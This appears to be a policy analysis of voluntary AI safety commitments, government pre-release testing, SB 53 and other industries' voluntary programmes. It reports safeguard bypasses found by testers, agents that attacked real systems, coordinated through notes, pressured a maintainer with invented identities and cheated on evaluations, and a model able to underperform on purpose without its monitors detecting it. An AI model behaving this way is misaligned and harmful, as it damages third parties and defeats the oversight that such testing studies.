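The EU's code of practice shows a selection effect more clearly. Companies that signed at least part of it scored 11 points higher on the 2025 Transparency Index than those that did not. But the companies and researchers wrote their reports for the index in May and June, and the code came out in July, so most of the gap must have existed before companies could sign. The index's researchers also doubt that the code affected the scores. An evaluator who ignored these dates might have credited the code with the 11-point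 gap.

A better test would follow signatories and non-signatories from before a promise until well after it, but the published scores allow only a very crude version. Six companies appear in all three editions of the Transparency Index. Five of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) signed the White House commitments in July 2023, and their average score was 38 in both 2023 and 2025. AI21 Labs, which never signed, rose from 25 to 66. These scores give no sign that signatories pulled ahead, but they do not show that signing is useless. The index changed most of its questions, its first edition came out three months after the signing, and AI21 Labs, the only non-signatory in this comparison, gained more than any other company when it responded to its draft scores.

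The Seoul frameworks are the best evidence that a voluntary promise changed what companies did. They were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and several companies that had never had a framework, including Meta, Amazon and xAI, published one or a draft in the days just before it. The timing suggests that the deadline prompted them. Unlike the White House promises, the Seoul promise had a deadline and called for a document that anyone could look for, and these features probably explain most of its effect. However, they did not get companies to write good frameworks.

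### How to write a promise that someone can check

Wang and colleagues recommend three changes to future commitments. The first is to state precisely both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. "Protect children" might become something like a named set of tests for sexual content involving minors, with results due by a certain date. The details could go in an appendix to keep the commitment itself readable.

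They also want commitments that fit the company. The White House asked all 16 signatories for essentially the same things, so even companies that mostly do not develop models were asked to strengthen their protection of model weights. A company can easily sign a promise that does not apply to it, but no one can judge whether the company kept it. The later 2024 commitments on sexual images gave Meta and Microsoft different duties based on the services they run.

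Finally, they want the public to be able to verify what companies did. They suggest that each company publish a report six months after signing, saying what it had done on every commitment and whether the commitments had changed its behaviour. Companies would have every reason to exaggerate that change. It would be more reliable for a government to record what each company does before offering a reward, and then pay only for the difference. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each, which shows that reporting is not burdensome. Companies should not be the only judges of their own compliance, though. Salesforce claimed credit for rewarding outsiders who find security flaws, but did not say whether the scheme covered its AI systems, and Wang and colleagues gave it no points.

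These recommendations apply equally to the White House Accord of September 2026, which has auditors and dates but no report to the public.

### California's law as a comparison

California has gone furthest in making these promises legally binding. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A large developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, so a model card that arrives three weeks late, as Google's did, could now be a violation. If the developer materially changes the safety framework the act requires, it must publish a justification within 30 days. A company that breaks these rules, or its own framework, faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

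There are signs that SB 53 has changed what companies put in writing. In December 2025, just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework that describes how it detects incidents and reports them to the authorities. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident, but SB 53 requires it to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

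The content of the frameworks has improved less. The institute's reviewers still found some without numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. SB 53 punishes companies for breaking rules they write themselves, which gives their lawyers a reason to make the rules loose. Anthropic replaced its main safety policy in February 2026, a month after the law took effect, and the new version weakened its commitment to pause. No evidence shows that the law caused this change, but it did not prevent it. The fine is also small. In the earlier hypothetical example, launching two weeks late cost a developer $10 million, ten times the maximum fine for skipping a step in its framework.

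The duty to report incidents also has gaps. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a greatly increased risk of catastrophe. Developers might not have to report a model that broke into a company's database and hurt nobody.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put California's SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design and disclose their own precautions, and the government gets some power to check them. The researchers call the law a critical first step, but think California still has to build up its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. The law has been in force for less than a year.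 It has produced documents and deadlines, but the government has barely begun to check companies' precautions.

SB 53 also does little for ordinary users. Its release reports must state a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, but the rest of the law concerns catastrophes. It doesn't require companies to tell someone who asks a chatbot about painkillers how often it is wrong about medicines. The law already requires large developers in California to publish a framework, so a reward for publishing one would pay them for complying. A voluntary reward would add most by paying for things the law doesn't require, such as measurable thresholds in a framework or error rates that customers can understand.

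## What government testing has changed at AI companies

Scorecards mostly measure what companies publish. Reports of government tests are more direct evidence because they describe specific models, weaknesses and sometimes repairs. They show that testers find problems and that companies fix at least some of them, although most of the evidence for the fixes comes from the companies. The case for paying companies to accept testing depends on whether they would have found and fixed the same problems on their own, and much less is known about that.

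### What testers found and companies fixed

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results on unnamed leading models in May 2024. The first results on named models came in late 2024, when the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI lists both tests as pre-deployment evaluations, though the reports came out after the models were on sale. The testers found that publicly known tricks got past Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most cases, and neither report describes a fix.

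On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of what they had changed because of government testing. The clearest case in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI had early access to the product and later attacked the released version, finding two new security flaws. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI's team first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, then found a way to exploit them that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

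The British institute worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until after the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and internal policy documents. Testers could read the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI also switched off individual defences so that testers could study the others. The two teams met about once a week.

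The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI changed product settings and enforcement rules, and retrained some of its classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. It did not disclose how many of the reports led to a fix. Near the end of testing, the institute could still get past the whole system, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded.

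Anthropic gave both institutes similar access, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The institutes tested several versions of the company's classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and continued afterwards. They could compare unprotected and fully protected versions of a model and see the classifiers' scores as they worked. They found several ways of hiding harmful requests from the classifiers. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses and improved its detection of others. In one case it rebuilt the safeguard's architecture, because a patch would have stopped one attack but left similar ones possible.

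Governments can also supply knowledge that a company cannot legally get elsewhere. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, on a classifier that detects attempts to misuse Claude for nuclear purposes. Anthropic now runs the classifier on real conversations.

The companies chose which findings to describe in these accounts. A weakness that OpenAI could not fix, or decided to accept, would probably not appear in a blog post about a successful partnership. But AISI welcomed both accounts on its website, so the companies are unlikely to have invented the fixes.

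### Tests and release dates

No public account shows a company delaying a launch because of something a government tester found. The table compares the main cases.

| Model | Tester | Kind of weakness | Response | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | Both institutes | Safeguards easy to get past | None published | None known |
| ChatGPT Agent (2025) | CAISI | Flaws that exposed users' accounts | Fixed in one business day | None; found after launch |
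| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (2025) | AISI | Gaps in biological safeguards | Several kinds of fix | None known |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | Both institutes | Gaps in safeguards against misuse | Patches and one redesign | None known |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | AISI | Ways past the cyber safeguards | Testing continued after launch | None known from AISI's tests |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | Amazon, then CAISI | Narrow way past the cyber safeguards | New classifier | Withdrawn for 19 days by government order |

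GPT-5.6 is the hardest case to judge. Penligent, a security vendor that summarised OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI found "universal" ways past the cyber safeguards in every round of testing up to launch. A universal bypass works for a whole class of harmful requests. The testers found some within hours, though with much more access than an ordinary user would have. OpenAI still released the model on 9 July. The release may have been reasonable, because the company relies on several layers of defence and no developer has made a model impossible to trick. But outsiders can't tell whether it was reckless, because the voluntary agreements, as announced, do not define a result bad enough to stop a launch.

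The government delayed GPT-5.6 for a time, but CAISI was only peripherally involved in that decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The article describes a similar pattern with Anthropic's models in June.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a less restricted version for a few trusted partners. Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* notes that it was unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to run the tests. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. A source familiar with the company said Anthropic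 had 90 minutes to comply.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including a competitor's, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government first let Mythos 5 return to a group that Fortune (2026) put at more than 100 American companies and agencies, then lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day.

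CAISI appears to have tested the model days before the ban, but the results seem to have had little influence on the decision. Transformer attributes the ban to a struggle between officials and business leaders whom the president listened to. Nearly two years of voluntary testing therefore did not protect Anthropic from losing its newest product overnight.

The government could therefore offer a reward that would cost it almost nothing. It could promise participating companies that, except in an emergency, officials will consult CAISI's findings and give the developer a fixed number of days to repair a weakness before restricting a model. A developer that feared a ban might value that promise more than a tax credit.

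### Would the companies have found the problems alone?

Timing matters in judging what government testing changed. If testers report a flaw two months before launch, the company might have found it in the remaining time. ChatGPT Agent was already on the market when CAISI found its two flaws, so OpenAI's own pre-release checks had missed them. CAISI found them before OpenAI did, though without CAISI, OpenAI might have found them a week later, or a criminal might have found them first.

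OpenAI says outside experts help it find "issues we might otherwise miss", a claim made more credible by its own extensive testing. It reported more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns on its biological safeguards in 2025, yet AISI still found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for automated searches for universal bypasses. If Penligent's summary is right, AISI kept finding such bypasses.

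But companies also discover a lot without government help. OpenAI concluded from its own investigation that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber ability in its risk framework. Anthropic runs public schemes that reward outsiders for reporting flaws. The most consequential bypass of 2026 came from Amazon. Outside testers may be necessary, but they may not need to work for a government.

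Some of the weaknesses may also matter less than they appear, because testers could see how the safeguards worked and did not have to worry about OpenAI closing their accounts. OpenAI points out that malicious users without this access would have struggled to find certain failures. Fixing those failures still helps, because attackers improve and details of the safeguards leak, but it prevents less harm than one might expect from the number of reports.

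OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous flagship. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 28 September, AISI published its own simulations, in which Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both findings can be true because a model can behave better on ordinary tasks and worse in a particular kind of difficult one. An outside tester can add value by choosing a situation that the company did not emphasise, although AISI published this result 25 days after Astra's release.

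A government could measure quite cheaply what testing adds. Before outside testing begins, the company would give officials a sealed list of the weaknesses it already knows about. If the company lists 20 and the testers report 12, nine of which are on the list, the testers have found three that the company had missed. Officials can check a few months later how many of the 12 the company has fixed. The government could require such a list as a condition of a reward, but the list would need careful protection because it would be very useful to an attacker. After several rounds, the government would have evidence of how much testing adds, which nobody has now.

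### When models under test attacked real systems

In the summer of 2026, models undergoing safety tests broke into real organisations' systems. OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic then disclosed three incidents of its own. According to Nolan, OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face attack to early May, when agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) struggled with security exercises and began leaving each other notes in an internal software repository. The agents later shared partial attacks and divided up work.

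Some of the failures happened at outside evaluators. Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers, told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but its setup mistake gave them access. The exercise's made-up target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model attacked that website, according to OpenAI (2026). A similar mistake at Irregular allowed a Meta model to break into another company's service and make unauthorised changes.

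The British government's testing also led to an incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models, in which agents had to attack a simulated network. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

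In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but judged that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm had depended on an alert person. Mistakes in some exercises made them appear impossible to solve within the rules, which may have encouraged the agents to break the rules. Agents also misbehaved in runs without these mistakes.

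Participation in government testing did not prevent any of this. OpenAI and Anthropic had each worked with both institutes for well over a year, and both models in the British incident were already in use outside the companies that developed them when AISI discovered the behaviour on 28 July. The tests also created the danger, because testers remove safeguards to find out what a model can do. If a government pays more companies to accept such tests, there will be more unprotected models in more laboratories.

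Outside testing revealed the behaviour. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and had published its account by the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed incidents without a government prompting them. But AISI could describe how two competitors' models behaved under the same conditions, which would be hard for either company to do.

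Testers have since changed their methods. AISI is restricting internet access, adding monitoring that can stop a test while it runs, and checking that its exercises are solvable. OpenAI promised to review how it approves tests with reduced safeguards. Any reward for testing should therefore depend on secure facilities. A law would also need to specify who compensates outsiders harmed by a test. Without one, a company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to refuse the riskiest tests, which are also the most informative.

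### Access that companies can withdraw

Governments have had trouble getting access to companies' models since they began testing. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed to let governments test their models. The following February, the Financial Times reported that the companies were pressing the British institute to explain which tests it was running, how long they would take and what would happen if it found a risk. In April 2024, Politico reported that the institute still could not test most leading companies' models before release.

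The institute's access to AI companies improved a great deal without the companies getting any tax credit or protection from lawsuits. By 2025 the institute was working inside OpenAI's and Anthropic's development process. It agreed to do closer research with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and with Microsoft in May 2026. The institute had hired skilled researchers in the meantime, and companies may have become more willing to give access once its findings proved useful to them.

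A company that has allowed government testing can still withhold a later model. Anthropic did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting. It had let AISI test Mythos 5, even though only selected American organisations could use that model. Anthropic had paused some outside cyber tests after the summer's incidents, but neither side has explained the decision on Mythos 5.1.

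In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from about 80% for Mythos 5. AISI was well placed to check that improvement because it had seen the older model misbehave, but it did not get the chance before launch. Incentives may be most needed to secure access that companies would rather not grant, such as testing by an institute whose earlier findings embarrassed them.

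### How much of the record is public

In May 2026, NIST counted more than 40 evaluations, but its website had only seven reports by the end of July, though that tally may miss some. Two are the 2024 reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The other five cover Chinese models: an early group of DeepSeek models, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. More than 30 evaluations seem to have no public report, and CAISI has apparently published none on an American model since it took that name in June 2025.

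The government mostly publishes the tests that need no voluntary agreement and keeps the others secret, largely because of CAISI's instructions. The administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, as CAISI explains in its DeepSeek report. CAISI needs no one's permission to test models whose developers release the weights.

American companies publish some of the government's test results themselves. OpenAI included sections on CAISI's biological and cyber tests in the system card for GPT-5.5. But companies can choose which results to include. Transformer observed that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing new, or the government or the companies may have preferred not to publish what it found.

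In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the president's order, the Wall Street Journal reported (Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). They also had it remove the announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Its joint report with AISI on Kimi K3 still came out in July. By November the centre had no permanent leader and its staff had started reporting informally to a White House office, former officials told the Associated Press (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

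Britain has usually published more than the United States about what government testing found in American models. Its institute released the results of cyber tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, as well as the findings on Astra.

Even published test results can be misleading. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. It also reported that models achieved more when allowed more computing power, so a test that limits computing power can understate what a model can do. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to, could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors detecting it. An incentive that pays for good scores would give companies little reason to correct these errors.

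### Disputes over who should test

Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the companies. Much of the argument concerns METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident. One of its lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, a former American government safety official who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). METR says that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Critics also object to some evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement long concerned about catastrophic risks from AI.

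Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them learned at the AI companies. A rule against ties to those companies would exclude much of the available expertise. The White House already lost some of it by removing Collin Burns as CAISI's director four days after he started in April. Officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. He had worked there and had given up shares to take the job. A narrower rule would probably work better for evaluators at METR or similar groups, such as requiring them to publish their financial and family ties and stay off cases those ties affect.

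The independence of government testers is also in question. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry, while others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models, which would give each reviewer equally strong motives to find faults and to steal ideas. A reward programme that accepts tests from several approved evaluators, at least one of them chosen by the government, would depend less on any single evaluator's independence.

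### Who remains outside

Nearly every major American frontier laboratory now takes part in government testing, though Meta was not part of the announced agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded in May that all of them take part.

The larger gap is in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The August framework reportedly covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that the government had not clearly defined which abilities or risks qualify. Leaving out open models spares their developers some work, but smaller companies fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Some do not know whether they could submit a model, so a clear invitation might help them more than money.

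Testing before release arguably matters most for open-weight models, which the framework leaves out. Anthropic could respond to the Amazon report by adding a classifier because its model ran on computers that it or its partners controlled. A developer that has released a model's weights cannot recall the copies or make users run a safeguard. Open models are also not far behind the leading ones. CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall, and AISI put it and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

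Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, and an American tax credit is unlikely to persuade their developers to accept testing by the US government. Access to American public contracts or certified-buyer credits might attract some of them, if Congress were willing to offer it. Another possibility is to reward companies for a standard waiting period between launching a hosted version and releasing the weights. This would be a modest thing to reward, and testers could use the time without seeing any company secrets. Moonshot AI, for example, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July, and UK AISI and CAISI tested the model in the interval (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

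Testing more companies would also require more testers. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget according to Associated Press figures, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years. In the earlier hypothetical example, the government paid each participating company $10 million, as much as CAISI's whole annual allocation. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that a House committee considered in June, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and give it a permanent legal basis, while the draft Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million. If the leading companies will accept tests without payment, the government should probably fund the testers first.

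## What voluntary programmes in other industries achieved

Nobody can yet measure what government testing adds at AI companies, but other industries have run voluntary programmes since the 1980s, some with rewards much like those now proposed for AI. Economists have compared the companies that joined with those that stayed out, and most of the results are disappointing. A few are good, and the differences between the programmes give some idea of why.

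### Separating a programme's effect from its members

If the factories in a voluntary pollution programme cut their average emissions from 100 tonnes a year to 70, the people who run it will probably announce a 30% reduction. But if factories outside the programme went from 60 tonnes to 50 over the same years, perhaps because a cleaner solvent came on the market, researchers can subtract that 10-tonne cut from the members' 30 and attribute the remaining 20 tonnes to the programme.

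Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences. It removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally, but it assumes that without the programme, members would have made the same cut as outsiders. That is doubtful here, because a factory that starts at 100 tonnes usually has more waste that it can cut cheaply.

A matched comparison pairs each member with an outsider of similar size, product and starting emissions. If outsiders that started near 100 tonnes got down to 72 without joining, the programme's apparent effect shrinks from 20 tonnes to 2. But researchers can match only on what they can observe, and databases don't record whether a factory's new manager cares about pollution. Such a manager may both join the programme and clean up the factory.

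To account for hidden differences, researchers look for an instrument, an outside factor that affects the decision to join but doesn't otherwise affect the result. Suppose a trade association happened to hold sign-up workshops in some towns. Half the factories there joined, compared with 30% elsewhere, and average emissions fell by 1 tonne more in the workshop towns. If the workshops affected emissions only by persuading an extra 20% of factories to join, then joining cut emissions by an average of 5 tonnes at those factories (1 divided by 0.2).

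This figure applies only to factories that the workshops persuaded to join. It is useful for studying incentives because a government offering a reward wants to know what the extra participants will do. The weak point is the assumption that the instrument is linked to the outcome only through participation in the programme. If the association chose towns where residents were already complaining about the smell, the programme's estimated effect would include the effect of those complaints.

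### The 33/50 programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began its first voluntary programme in 1991. It wrote to the chief executives of thousands of companies, starting with the 600 largest polluters, and asked them to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed.

Companies that joined the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme got very little in return. The agency named them in its reports and sent them certificates. It set no targets for individual companies and did not penalise those that dropped out. It also promised that participation would be "enforcement neutral" (quoted in Innes and Sam 2008), so members could expect no relief from inspections.

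The agency calculated that releases had halved by 1994, a year ahead of its target. But it measured from 1988, so the total included three years of cuts that companies made before the programme existed.

The first careful evaluation, Khanna and Damon's *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program* (1999), was still favourable. It studied chemical companies and corrected for differences between those that joined and those that didn't. It found that the programme produced a statistically significant fall in toxic releases between 1991 and 1993. The programme also lowered members' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profits.

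*Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2007) covers 19 groups of manufacturing industries over the longer period to 1995. It concludes that emissions had been falling anyway and that the programme had not caused the decline.

The raw figures show how much the results depend on the choice of comparison. A later paper, *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011), reports these figures, which are the percentages by which companies cut the 17 chemicals between 1991 and 1995.

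| Companies compared | Joined | Did not join |
|---|---|---|
| 368 publicly traded companies | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| All 7,430 companies in the agency's data | 41.8% | 30.4% |

The first row is probably the fairer comparison, because listed companies resemble each other more than they resemble small private firms. Judged by the second row alone, the programme would seem to have worked quite well. Neither row corrects for selection.

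The 2011 paper also examined individual factories. A company counted as a member even if only one of its factories took part, so its other factories got the good publicity without taking part. Among 2,034 factories whose owners had joined, Vidovic and Khanna compared the 126 that had made their own commitment to the agency with the rest. The committed factories did not cut their releases significantly more once the researchers allowed for other influences.

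*Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) also used factory data but reached the opposite conclusion, that participants cut releases significantly faster than non-participants. The effect looked weaker in company-level data. The comparison groups differed because Vidovic and Khanna's main sample left out factories whose owners had never joined. After two decades, economists still disagreed about whether the programme had done anything, so any effect was probably not large.

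One voluntary environmental programme may have changed how factories dealt with waste. *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* followed about 12,000 plants and found that participants took up more pollution-reduction practices than other plants while the programme ran, even for chemicals it did not target. After it ended, they kept their lead only in recycling, recovery and treatment, and shifted towards treatment. They lost their lead in the better approach, using fewer toxic materials to begin with.

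### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code of conduct that all its members had to adopt.

The codes listed more than 100 management practices but let each company choose its own targets. For example, a company had to run a continuing programme to reduce waste, but it could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each year the chief executive signed a self-assessment. The association could expel members that ignored the codes but had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

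The best-known evaluation is *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by King and Lenox. They followed 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996 using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their releases. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Then they predicted each facility's emissions from its size and product, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

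Companies that joined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, polluted more than comparable companies when it began, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own past, so they were cautious about saying that membership did harm. They were more confident that it had not helped. The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half in those years, so anyone who looked only at members would have seen an impressive improvement.

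*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used instrumental variables to study 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. One set of instruments came from other plants owned by the same company. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company, including its plant in Louisiana. The New Jersey pressure should not affect pollution in Louisiana in any other way, unless Dow installs the same new equipment there.

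On this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so joining cancelled roughly four years of that decline. The size of the increase is uncertain. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found a 7 to 9% rise in the intensity of air pollution, and only in some of its calculations. None of the three analyses found that members on average cut pollution more than outsiders.

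Joining might make a company pollute more because it reduces outside pressure. King and Lenox call membership a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike. They point out that it also works as insurance, because after an accident a member can cite the code to show that it followed accepted practice. AI bills that would let a certified company cite its certificate in court offer similar protection, and the chemical industry's record suggests that the certificate must be hard to get.

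Responsible Care did better on accidents than on pollution. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) used instrumental variables to estimate that it prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Their matched comparison gave 0.66, and even that smaller reduction would save $180 million a year. One plausible explanation for the difference from pollution is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and may kill its workers, while legal pollution mostly harms other people. A company therefore has good reason to use what it learns from other members about preventing accidents.

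The trade association answered some of the criticism by requiring outside certification from 2005, where previously there had been no independent checks. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

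This result casts doubt on the idea that auditors will make AI pledges work. The probable explanation is what the chemical auditors certified. If a code requires a waste-reduction procedure, auditors check for the procedure, and a factory can have an excellent one and still pollute. Audits of AI companies' internal controls could easily have the same problem.

Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that one chemical company's accident did less harm to other companies after the industry set up its self-regulatory programme, Responsible Care. AI companies also share a reputation, so they have a motive to create a joint programme whether or not it makes their models safer. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports a 24% fall in the most serious class of process safety events, but the figure covers only members, so it can't show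 what membership contributed.

### Rewards for reporting one's own faults

In the early 1990s some American companies audited their own environmental performance, reported the violations they found and were fined for them. According to *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), the best-known case involved the brewer Coors in Colorado. Several states responded by letting companies keep their audits out of court, and others considered immunity for companies that reported and corrected violations. The EPA compromised in 1995 with the first version of its audit policy, which cuts fines for self-reported violations.

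Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Toffel and Short concluded that these companies had earned the reduced scrutiny they received from regulators.

In an earlier version of the study, which Toffel and Short circulated in 2008, facilities with clean records that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, but those with a history of violations showed no such improvement. A regulator that gave every self-reporting company the same relief would therefore relax oversight of some that had not improved. An AI agency could avoid this by offering lighter supervision only after a company had fixed the problems found in earlier tests.

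Companies also choose which violations to disclose. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* compared violations reported under the audit policy with those the agency's inspectors found. The self-reported violations were typically minor and more often concerned paperwork than emissions. Even so, the agency learned at little cost of violations it might never have looked for.

American aviation has a voluntary reporting programme that protects individuals instead of companies. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes and near misses in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration funds it, but NASA runs it and removes names from the reports before anyone else sees them. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The protection does not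 cover accidents or crimes.

Researchers have no good estimate of how many crashes NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has prevented. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but engines, radar, training and cockpit warning systems also improved. The system has collected well over a million reports, which at least shows that people will admit mistakes if they trust the recipient. NASA cannot punish pilots and has no airline customers to please. An AI version could let an engineer report that a safeguard failed without first persuading the company to disclose it.

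### Workplaces that police themselves

The Voluntary Protection Programs reward members with fewer government inspections, which might appeal to AI companies. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) created them in 1982 for workplaces with exemplary safety systems. Members fly a special flag and are exempt from routine inspections, although OSHA still investigates deaths, serious injuries and complaints.

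Arbel cites the scheme as proof that public recognition works, because members' injury rates are about 50% below their industries' averages. But to join, a workplace must already have had a good safety system for at least a year and an injury rate below its industry's average in at least one of the previous three years. Much of the gap is therefore probably a selection effect.

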